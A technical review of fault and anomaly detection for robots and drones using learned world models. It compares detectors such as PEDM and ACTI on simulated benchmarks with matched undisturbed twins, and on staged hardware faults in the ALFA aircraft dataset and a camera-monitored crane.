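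Li and colleagues tested 254 simulated faults in three tasks. For the weakest faults, the plain residual had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.60. Values below 0.5 are possible because a fault can reduce surprise. It may cancel part of the model's own error, and a weakened motor moves things less, which makes the next image easier to predict. The directional score beat the best competing detector by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every score was near its maximum. The measured values were within 0.05 of the theory's predictions.

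However, the designer has to name the possible faults in advance, and a collision or a wet floor does not distort the command. The alarms that triggered corrections also pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault, and a single robot would take about 50 times longer to collect that evidence. With a second world model, the pooled alarms detected all 113 faults, 104 of them at the first opportunity, and never sounded on held-out nominal data.

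If the model's error differs between recording sessions but stays constant within each, a detector cannot find a fault smaller than this variation by pooling episodes from one session, however many it combines. Li and colleagues prove this. Their remedy is to record nominal runs in the same session and measure the fault relative to them.

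## Tests that compare each run with an undisturbed twin

A surprise score can rise during an episode even if the environment never changes. For example, a dynamics model may predict a robot's slow first steps well and its faster later steps less well. If an experimenter disturbs the robot partway through and compares the scores before and after, the difference includes both the effect of the disturbance and this ordinary rise in model error. Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. both make this before-and-after comparison, following the design of earlier tests.

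Choosing the onset at random doesn't solve the problem, because disturbed steps still come later in the episode on average. A score that rose steadily from start to finish, whether or not there was a disturbance, would reach an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The bias can also lower the AUROC, as it did for the density scores in PEDM's original tests.

### Matching the timesteps

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues give every disturbed run a twin with the same policy and random seed but no disturbance, so the two runs are identical until the disturbance begins. The detector scores both runs, and the matched-time comparison uses the AUROC to compare the disturbed run's scores after that point with the twin's scores from the same timesteps.

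In the following invented example, the detector's scores rise over the episode, and a disturbance that begins at step 5 has no effect on them.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed run | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Undisturbed twin | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Within the disturbed run, all four later scores are higher than all four earlier ones, so the AUROC is 1. When the disturbed run's later scores are compared with the twin's last four, they are higher in 8 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the apparent detection came entirely from the drift.

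The matched AUROC still compares each disturbed score with all of the twin's scores after the onset, including those from other timesteps. Drift can therefore still hide a detection, although it can no longer create one. Suppose the nominal score rises evenly from 0 to 10 over the compared steps, and a disturbance adds 1 to every score. The disturbed run scores higher than its twin at every timestep, but the AUROC is only $1 - 0.9^2/2 = 0.595$.

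A fault can also put the two runs in different phases of the task. If a weak engine delays a landing by 40 steps, the disturbed spacecraft is still flying after its twin has landed, and the next state is easy to predict on the ground. The disturbed run then gets higher scores even if the model's error in flight is no larger than usual. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count such consequences as part of the fault. That is reasonable for testing an alarm, but a good matched-time AUROC then doesn't prove that the detector responded to the changed physics.

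The method works only for evaluation, and in practice only in a simulator, because a robot in operation has no twin and an experimenter can't repeat a real run with the same random events.

### One lander and eight detectors

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated the benchmark in July 2026 with a single policy that lands a spacecraft in LunarLander. They fitted eight detectors to 30 undisturbed episodes and tested them on 20 disturbed episodes for each of nine anomalies. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the disturbance always began at step 166.

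To measure drift directly, they scored undisturbed runs and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. These runs contain nothing to detect, so a detector whose scores don't drift should get an AUROC of 0.5. One of the eight detectors, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly a trajectory diverges from similar nominal ones. It got 0.812 on this null test. Its average AUROC over the nine real anomalies fell from 0.901 with the usual comparison to 0.539 with matched timesteps, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from drift.

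PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874 but still had the highest average. A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations, such as means and spreads, came second with 0.839. Ensemble disagreement reached 0.720.

Subtracting the effect of drift is a poor substitute for using a twin. Mittag and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score, which is the ordinary AUROC minus the null AUROC plus 0.5, but they use it only as a diagnostic. PEDM's null AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, so its adjusted score would be 0.76 to 0.80, well below the matched 0.874. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, drift can raise it only slightly when a disturbance already separates most scores, so subtracting drift's full effect removes too much.

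The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each anomaly, and the time that detector took to raise an alarm. The first five anomalies alter the recorded readings after the run has finished, so the policy never reacts to them. The other four act on the simulator while the policy is flying.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps, maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
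| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Density of states | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings delayed by a few steps | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command stuck | Density of states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Dynamics scaled gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
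| Dynamics scaled only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM did best on all three anomalies that scale the dynamics, the kind of change it was designed for. A density detector with no dynamics model did best on the stuck engine, an actuator fault. The fault soon drove the spacecraft into unusual states, so this result doesn't show that the detector can identify a stuck engine.

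At severity $\sigma$, the scaled dynamics multiply every change in state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$, and PEDM's results depend strongly on this factor.

| Severity | Factor | PEDM's matched-time AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The main result of 0.927 therefore comes from a spacecraft whose state changes more than twice as much per step as it should. At 15%, detection from single transitions is only slightly better than chance.

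Even the 15% change may be easier to detect than a real change in mass or friction. A spacecraft falling at 1 m/s moves 5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, whatever its mass. Extra mass would change how its velocity responds to the engines, but its position would still follow from its velocity. Scaling every state variable moves it 5.75 centimetres instead, which is inconsistent with its measured velocity. A dynamics model can learn the relation between position and velocity very accurately from nominal data, so violations should be easy to detect.

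### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM ranked the scaled dynamics well, but its average delay was 297 steps, close to the maximum of 334 assigned to episodes with no alarm. As few as three of the 20 episodes may have had an alarm. When the dynamics were scaled only during main-engine firing, no episode had one.

The cause is PEDM's threshold, which is the highest score on held-out nominal data. One badly predicted touchdown can set the threshold for the whole episode, including phases in which nominal scores are low. Drift therefore makes a detector look better in a test than it is, and also delays its alarms in use.

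The time-series statistics detected the same scaled dynamics after 27 steps, with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899. An operator would probably prefer them, although their percentile threshold also allows more false alarms. Speed alone is a poor guide, because the cumulative sum detected the main-engine anomaly fastest, after 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, which is worse than chance.

In the Reacher tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM's alarms were still usually late when its scores were accumulated over time, even though its AUROCs were high.

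### A forward and a reverse model

In a larger follow-up, Mittag and colleagues tested an idea from statistical physics. Physicists compare the probability of a sequence of events with the probability of the same sequence in reverse. The detector, called ACTI for action-conditioned transition irreversibility, does something similar with two learned models. A forward model $q_f$ predicts the change from the present state to the next. A reverse model $q_r$ receives the next state and predicts the step back. Their contrast is

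$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The hope was that a transition that is merely hard to predict would be hard in both directions, so the difficulty would cancel. The detector then measures how far the contrast is from its nominal value at that timestep,

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},$$

where $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast over nominal episodes. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$.

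The table shows how the calculation works for invented log-likelihoods when $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are both 0.5.

| Transition | Forward | Reverse | Contrast | $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, easy to predict | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nominal, hard to predict | −3.0 | −3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shift that mainly affects the forward model | −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 8.0 |
| Shift that affects both models equally | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

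The contrast removes the false alarm in the second row, as intended. But it also removes the evidence in the last row, where a real shift makes both predictions worse by a similar amount. This could happen often, because both models learn from the same transitions.

The absolute value is important. In the video game Breakout, the absolute deviation had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.491 for the signed contrast and 0.548 for its negative. Faults evidently moved the contrast in both directions.

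### Six environments and ten policies each

The follow-up covers LunarLander, a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), three walking or running robots in the MuJoCo simulator (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and repeated the procedure for each policy, including fitting and calibrating the detectors. Their confidence intervals therefore reflect differences between policies, which a test with one policy cannot measure.

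They also chose the disturbance strengths without looking at any detector's scores. They used a pilot policy to measure how much each anomaly changed the recorded data, then chose five strengths that produced roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest achievable effect. They excluded combinations of anomaly and environment where a stronger setting reduced the effect or where they couldn't find five distinct levels, which left 39 of the 54. Only four anomalies remained in every environment, and the main results average over these four.

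| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 15% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 12.5 |
| One deterministic forward model | 0.911 | 24% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46.4 |
| Time-series statistics | 0.898 | 22% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27.1 |
| Distance from nominal states and actions | 0.862 | 35% | 59.9 |

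PEDM, which uses five probabilistic networks and sampling, outperformed a single deterministic network that scores the standardised residual by only 0.006. PEDM took 222 microseconds per transition, the single network 0.6 and ACTI 1.7. All three are fast enough for a robot that acts 20 times a second, which allows 50 milliseconds per step. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the environment, so it can exceed that limit.

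ACTI's lead of 0.041 over PEDM comes disproportionately from Breakout, where the gap is 0.104, compared with 0.007 to 0.021 on the three MuJoCo robots. Breakout's input is also unusual, because a fixed random projection compresses four game frames into 128 numbers.

With this looser threshold, the 95th percentile of nominal scores, PEDM raised alarms within 12.5 steps on average. A detector that raised independent random alarms on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps, so this is only modest evidence that PEDM detected the changes. ACTI's 11.1 steps are stronger evidence, because its neighbouring scores share 19 of their 20 terms, so its false alarms should come in bursts. If each burst lasted 20 steps, one would occur by chance only about every 400 steps.

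In the earlier results, DEXTER surprisingly outperformed PEDM for disturbances of 1%. Here, PEDM did better at the weakest of the five strengths, with an AUROC of 0.827 against DEXTER's 0.780. Unlike in the earlier results, DEXTER improved with the size of the disturbance, reaching 0.962 at the strongest. The null test found significant drift in the scores of eight detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, but not in DEXTER's. This is evidence against score drift, which had seemed a likely explanation for DEXTER's earlier values. The question remains open because the six environments tested here include neither CartPole nor Reacher, where those values occurred.

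### Where ACTI's gain came from

To test the physics-inspired idea, Mittag and colleagues built a version with only the forward model and the same network size, calibration and smoothing. ACTI raised alarms 2.2 steps later than this version, a statistically significant delay, and its AUROC was lower by a non-significant 0.002. The forward-only version also did slightly but significantly better on a measure of precision. The reverse model therefore had no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version over their original method.

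They offer two explanations. Calibration at each timestep may already remove much of the prediction difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel, and the two models' errors may be too strongly correlated for the reverse model to add much.

ACTI's recommended detector takes the negative log-likelihood of each transition, measures its distance from the nominal average at that timestep, and smooths the result. This closely resembles the typicality test, except that the expected value comes from recorded episodes instead of the model's entropy. Errors in the predicted variance therefore matter less, since they also affect the nominal average.

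| Component | Gain in AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring each alone | 0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Including the action | 0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Calibrating each timestep separately | 0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Adding a distance from nominal states and actions | −0.001 | 4.7 steps longer |

The values for smoothing and calibration come from the middle disturbance strength, and the other two are averages over all five strengths. Smoothing raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, a gain almost as large as ACTI's average lead over PEDM, whose score was not smoothed. A smoothed PEDM might close much of the gap, but it was not among the fifteen detectors. Smoothing should help most when a fault is weak and persistent, as with the sliding block, and ACTI's lead was indeed largest at the weakest strength, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored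 0.827.

If the 20 scores were independent, averaging them would reduce their noise by a factor of about 4.5, and detection should improve more than it did unless it was already near its maximum. The modest gain suggests that errors at neighbouring steps are similar, so averaging cancels only part of them.

When a run has no undisturbed twin, calibration at each timestep compares it with an average nominal run instead. This helps even under the matched-time comparison because it removes the drift that can hide a small shift among the pooled scores. However, it requires episodes that start the same way and proceed at a similar pace. For example, a delivery robot that drives a different route every day has no typical score for step 300.

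Including the action helped only a little, partly because the policies chose nearly the same action each time they reached a given state. A model could therefore infer most of the action from the state. The action should be much more informative under a controller with memory, like the one that held the block at constant speed.

A pilot had suggested a major benefit from including the action, which appeared to add 0.09, nine times the later estimate. The pilot used one policy and the ordinary comparison within episodes. The later test changed both, so the matched timesteps may not account for the whole reduction.

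The last row of the table covers the occupancy score, the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action from the nominal average. Used alone, the score had an AUROC between 0.683 in LunarLander and 0.936 in Humanoid. Adding it to ACTI raised the AUROC in Acrobot from 0.951 to 0.966 but did not help on average.

This is weak evidence against occupancy scores, because all four anomalies in the main average also disrupt the transitions. A better test would put the agent in an unfamiliar state without changing the physics, for example by laying a robot on its back on a dry floor.

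### Results for changed dynamics

Three of the four anomalies in the main average are corrupted readings: random noise, readings set to zero, and readings with a sudden offset and more variation. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affects the live environment. The averages of 0.958 for ACTI and 0.917 for PEDM therefore mostly measure how well the methods detect sensor faults.

Mittag and colleagues report results for the scaled dynamics separately for the environments where these anomalies passed the selection. The table lists all eight combinations, with AUROCs averaged over the five strengths. Its ACTI results are for the version without the action, which performed similarly to the full version.

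| Environment and change | PEDM | ACTI without the action | Time-series statistics | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.723 | 0.536 |
| LunarLander, gradual scaling | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.526 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.621 | 0.587 |
| Acrobot, gradual scaling | 0.894 | 0.879 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Acrobot, scaling after one action only | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.490 | 0.512 |
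| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.727 | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.843 |
| Breakout, gradual scaling | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Breakout, scaling after one action only | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.586 | 0.519 |

PEDM's average over these eight is 0.75, far below its 0.917 in the main comparison. In LunarLander and Acrobot, PEDM and ACTI score within 0.02 of each other, and the time-series statistics score clearly lower. These results support using a dynamics model when the dynamics change, but give little reason to prefer PEDM or ACTI over the other.

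Ensemble disagreement is close to chance in all five rows for LunarLander and Acrobot (0.51 to 0.59), as expected for a score that ignores the observed next state. Its 0.864 in the main comparison is therefore almost no evidence of its ability to detect changed physics. Disagreement did better in two of the three Breakout rows, possibly because the experimenters scaled the observations instead of the game's internal state, which gave the networks distorted inputs.

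On LunarLander, PEDM averages 0.791 across the five severities tested in the earlier benchmark and 0.790 across ten newly trained policies in the follow-up. The two studies tested different severities, so the close match is partly luck, but the earlier result doesn't seem to depend on one unusual policy.

The table omits HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because strong scaling made their simulations numerically unstable and the action-dependent version failed the selection for other reasons. The only matched-time evidence about a fault in the live environment for walking robots therefore comes from stuck actuators. Neither study varied friction or body mass directly.

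### Replication by other researchers

The same three researchers wrote both studies, and the follow-up uses the first study's software. As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a matched-time test of these detectors. Bias in the follow-up is less likely because the researchers fixed the three main comparisons before seeing any detector's results, and they reported that the central idea behind their own method added nothing. They also released the first benchmark's code, policy and results, so others can check it.

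The experiments by Aljaafari and colleagues can't fill this gap. They include no undisturbed twins, and one of the researchers also worked on DEXTER. The team's ten AUROCs for PEDM under Reacher's physical disturbances match those of Nasvytis and colleagues to two decimal places, so both sets probably come from the same runs.

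## Results on physical machines

Experimenters can't repeat a real aircraft's flight exactly, because the gusts and battery charge will differ, so they have no identical fault-free run for comparison. Instead, they compare the part of a run after a fault with the part before it, or with separate fault-free runs. Comparing parts of the same run introduces the bias that matched timesteps remove in a simulator. Comparing separate runs mixes the effect of the fault with every other difference between them.

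### Staged failures of a model aircraft

*ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) contains recordings of 47 autonomous flights by a model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan. In 37 flights, an operator on the ground sent a command that switched off the engine (23 flights) or locked one or more of the movable surfaces that steer the aircraft (14). The other ten flights had no fault. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), another collection of drone flights, calls ALFA the most commonly used dataset for drone anomalies.

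These faults are sudden and complete, and they exist only in software. The parts were healthy and worked again as soon as the safety pilot took over. The dataset has no gradual faults or sensor faults, and it leaves out many failures that could destroy the aircraft. The fault labels can be up to 0.2 seconds late, so differences of a tenth of a second in detection delay mean little.

The recordings also have a timing problem that most simulators lack. The aircraft logged its tilt 20 to 25 times a second but its GPS position only four or five times a second. A position can therefore be a quarter of a second old when a detector uses it, and at 15 m/s the aircraft has moved almost 4 metres in that time. A dynamics model can learn a constant lag from nominal data, but a varying lag adds to the residual.

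In *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) tested a simple learned predictor on 22 flights that later became part of ALFA. It predicts the aircraft's roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (nose up or down) as a weighted sum of the last second of commands and responses. It learns the weights during the flight and updates them after every reading, so it needs no earlier training data, but it takes about eight seconds to settle. The method raises an alarm when a prediction error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations.

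The detector found 15 of the 17 faults and raised false alarms in two flights. In one of them, the alarm came before the fault, so the flight also counted as a miss.

| Fault | Flights | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off | 7 | 2.28 | 3.37 |
| Rudder stuck to one side | 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Elevator stuck at neutral | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ailerons stuck at neutral | 4 | 3.31 | 5.60 |
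| Rudder and ailerons stuck at neutral | 1 | 3.48 | 3.48 |

Ailerons control roll, so one stuck at neutral makes little difference until the autopilot commands a turn. The long delays for aileron faults are probably due to this lack of evidence while the aircraft flies level.

The detector raised two false alarms in 29 minutes of flight, or about four an hour, but so small a count is compatible with any rate between about 0.5 and 15 an hour. Some false alarms would be likely even with a perfect model, because the detector checks four signals 25 times a second, and Gaussian noise alone would exceed 4.5 standard deviations about once in 29 minutes.

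Keipour and colleagues learn the model in flight because an aircraft's dynamics can change between flights, for example when a delivery drone carries a different parcel. A model fitted to earlier flights would then be wrong from take-off. However, a model that keeps updating can also learn to treat a gradual fault as normal, and they warn that the method may miss such faults.

Li, Wei and colleagues, in *AeroGuard* (2026), combine a linear predictor of this kind with a recurrent network and give more weight to whichever has been more accurate recently. On ALFA, the combination had a precision of 87.5% and found 93.3% of faults. They also added artificial faults to drone data. When the readings drifted slowly from their true values, the combination detected 27 of 30 cases, compared with 13 for the linear predictor alone, but it raised false alarms in seven of 30 normal cases, compared with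 three.

AeroGuard's reported detection time of 0.16 seconds on ALFA appears to leave out the wait for readings to arrive, because it equals the processing time per reading multiplied by the number of readings needed. Detection took about 170 readings, which would take about seven seconds to collect at 25 readings a second.

### False alarms per hour

Few hardware studies report how often a detector would disturb an operator. Sezgin (2026) does so for ALFA in *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting*. A small recurrent network receives five seconds of 52 measurements, including commands, tilt, speed, throttle and battery readings, and predicts all 52 a tenth of a second later. The score is the mean squared prediction error. Sezgin trained the network only on fault-free data and tested it on complete flights held out from training. Training keeps each recording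 session's data separate and shares only network weights, but pooling all the data gave almost the same AUROC (0.904 compared with 0.908).

The same scores can produce very different alarms, depending on the threshold and how long a score must stay above it. In the table, "separate" means that each recording session has its own threshold. The last column shows how often random false alarms at the stated rate would fall within 16 seconds of a fault, the average length of recording after an engine failure.

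| Threshold and required duration | Faulty flights detected | Median delay (s) | False alarms per hour | Detected by chance within 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no minimum | 87.8% | 0.44 | 202 | 59% |
| Shared, no minimum | 87.2% | 0.72 | 66 | 25% |
| Separate, 0.3 s | 86.1% | 1.75 | 27 | 11% |
| Shared, 0.5 s | 82.8% | 3.38 | 8.2 | 4% |
| Shared and stricter, 2 s | 72.2% | 6.05 | 4.4 | 2% |

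The fourth row is the most convincing because chance explains very little of its 82.8%. In the first row, random alarms alone could have "detected" more than half of the engine failures. Sezgin considers 66 false alarms an hour too many for unattended use, and none of the 56 settings tested produced fewer than four an hour. Even the lower rates are uncertain. The rate of 8.2 an hour comes from 26 false alarms over five trainings of the network, all tested on the same 38 minutes (approximately) of nominal flight.

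Almost all of that nominal flight time comes from the minutes before a fault. The fault-free flights last 56 seconds on average, and the method excludes the first 35 seconds of each flight while it collects a baseline. Sezgin counts 11 fault-free flights, but Keipour and colleagues list ten. *TGTV* (2026), which tests another detector on ALFA, lists ten fault-free flights and one with no fault labels. If the unlabelled flight contained a fault, a correct alarm on it would count as a false alarm.

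Sezgin's AUROC compares scores from before and after the fault within each flight, so it may partly reflect score drift unrelated to the fault. ALFA's fault-free flights are too short to test well for that drift.

### Normal flights that look faulty

Sezgin notes that the size of the prediction error varies between flights because of wind, payload, sensor offsets and the aircraft's trim (the settings that keep it level). To correct for this, the detector compares the current error $s_t$ with errors from between 5 and 35 seconds earlier:

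$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m_t}{1.4826\,q_t},$$

where $m_t$ is the median of the earlier errors and $q_t$ is their typical distance from the median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the errors are Gaussian.

The detector raised 462 false alarms an hour without the correction and 202 with it. More than half of the false alarms without the correction therefore seem to have come from normal variation in the error. The uncorrected detector had the highest detection rate, 96.1%, but random alarms at 462 an hour would fall within 16 seconds of a fault in 87% of flights.

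The correction, like an adaptive threshold, can hide a lasting fault. Twenty seconds after a fault begins, half of the comparison window already consists of data recorded during the fault. This problem would rarely show up in ALFA, because most of its engine-failure recordings end too soon. The correction would also hide the wear of a motor that degrades over months, because the motor's behavior would never stand out from the previous half-minute.

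A stricter test kept whole recording sessions out of training. The aircraft and airport were the same, but conditions such as the weather and sensor offsets could differ. With the settings in the table's fourth row, detection fell from 82.8% to 71.1% of faulty flights, the median delay rose from 3.4 to 8.1 seconds, and false alarms rose slightly to 9.4 an hour. However, the AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.928. The scores still ranked faulty flight above normal flight within each recording, but a threshold from earlier sessions no longer suited the new one.

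Wind and battery charge varied naturally to some extent across the thirteen sessions, but the flights were not designed to cover different payloads or states of wear, both of which can resemble a fault. As with the sliding block, a heavier load can have the same effect on the next state as a weaker motor. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) warns that fault detectors based on physical models may perform worse when the payload or the style of flight changes.

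### A crane monitored by cameras

The crane experiment by Beddow and colleagues is larger and has more fault-free runs. Five people operated a real crane for 240 runs, of which 80 were normal. In 40 runs, something struck the payload or its cable. In the other 120, the experimenters reduced the speed of one of three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of normal. These faults were also staged, and the model had been trained only on simulated cranes.

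The system has two alarm signals, one from the prediction error and one from the physical parameters it infers from recent movement. The table gives their average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across sensitivity levels. A random signal scores 0.17. A run with a fault counts as detected only if an alarm sounds during the fault, and a normal run counts as correct only if no alarm sounds.

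| Signal | Motion capture, encoders and joystick readings | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Inferred parameters | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With cameras alone, the average precision of the prediction error falls by almost half. One likely reason is that the system calculates joint speeds from differences between successive positions. At 20 images a second, independent errors of 0.1° in each joint angle produce an error of about 2.8° per second in the speed. The inferred parameters are less sensitive to this noise because the system infers them from 64 time steps, or 3.2 seconds of movement.

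As the designers intended, the prediction error was much better at detecting collisions, and the inferred parameters were best at detecting moderate motor faults. The parameters became less reliable when a motor stopped completely, which is outside the simulated range of motor strengths.

Beddow and colleagues also used the crane to measure how much adaptation hides a fault. In a version with a recurrent predictor, they let the predictions use the current parameter estimates instead of the nominal ones. The average precision of the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with good sensors and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras.

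A learned model also detected changes better than a carefully fitted physics simulator. The simulator's prediction errors reached an average precision of 0.77 with good sensors, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary recurrent world model.

The crane results do not include false alarms per hour or detection delays, although the motor-strength estimates took about four seconds to settle after a fault. The experimenters also excluded runs in which a camera lost sight of the payload or its markers. Such losses would probably cause false alarms in a working port or factory.

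The normal runs shared one set of operating conditions, and Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless change in conditions may set off the alarm. For example, payload mass is one of the seven physical parameters the system learned to infer, so a crane lifting a heavier but permitted load should produce unusual parameter estimates even if every part is working. The operator would have to record new reference runs for that load or accept the alarms.

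### Contact, damage and terrain

A long-established way to detect a robot arm's collisions is to compare its momentum with the momentum that its motor torques should have produced. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that the difference stays near zero when the arm moves freely. After a collision, it becomes non-zero for the joints between the base and the point of contact, which indicates which part of the arm was hit. The method uses equations for the arm's physics instead of a learned model. Friction or a tool that the equations leave out would also make the difference non-zero, which is one reason to learn the dynamics from data.

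*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs above 0.96 for detecting failures in cabling and screwing tasks from signals such as force and torque. The failures included misaligned parts and obstructed targets. These results are good evidence that unexpected contact shows up clearly in force readings, but they provide little evidence about detecting a weak motor or a heavier payload.

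Legged robots provide a more direct example of damage. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), a robot used a learned model of its own movement to walk forward. The experimenters replaced its right hind leg with one whose lower part they had cut in half. The model's predictions then disagreed with the movement that a second network measured from camera images, so the error contained information about the damage. The robot collected 7,000 steps of random joint movement over about 30 minutes and retrained the model. The error then fell, and the robot could walk forward again. But this single staged case doesn't show how often the same error would occur with a healthy leg on an unfamiliar floor.

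Controllers that adapt their models during operation provide similar indirect evidence. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds a neural network to the standard equations for a four-rotor drone and trains it in flight on one-step prediction errors, so the network learns the forces the equations leave out. *Learning Image-Conditioned Dynamics Models for Control of Under-actuated Legged Millirobots* (2017) gives a small legged robot's dynamics model a picture of the ground, so its predictions can differ between terrains.

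Both methods depend on residuals that reflect real differences in dynamics, but neither raises an alarm. A controller can correct for a gust, a new battery and a damaged rotor without distinguishing between them, but an alarm triggered by the gust or the battery would be a false positive.

### Staged faults and natural wear

A software fault has an exact start time, so researchers can measure detection delay, but its effects may differ from those of a broken part. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they injected into AeroGuard's test flights can't fully reproduce a seized motor or a damaged propeller, and they did not test worn actuators.

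Physical damage is more realistic but harder to introduce during a run. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses 18 flights of a six-rotor drone with blade damage as its main test. The damage was present at take-off, so the data can't show how quickly a detector would respond to a blade that chips in flight. The flights also provide little training data. A recurrent network that reconstructs sensor readings reached an AUROC of only 0.551, which the paper attributes to overfitting on about 800 healthy windows.

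Some experimenters physically damage the machine while it is operating. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a drone's propeller struck a sponge, which tilted the drone and caused the motor to fail. The fault starts realistically, but the collision also disturbs the flight, so a detector might respond to the impact and not to the failed motor.

None of these tests followed a part as it wore out. Wear is especially difficult to test because the machine's other conditions change over the same months. A practical experiment could swap a new motor and a worn one repeatedly within the same day. Each motor would run the same route with full and nearly empty batteries, and with several permitted loads. The runs would still not be identical, but the experimenter could measure whether changing the motor raises the residual more than changing the battery or the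 load does.
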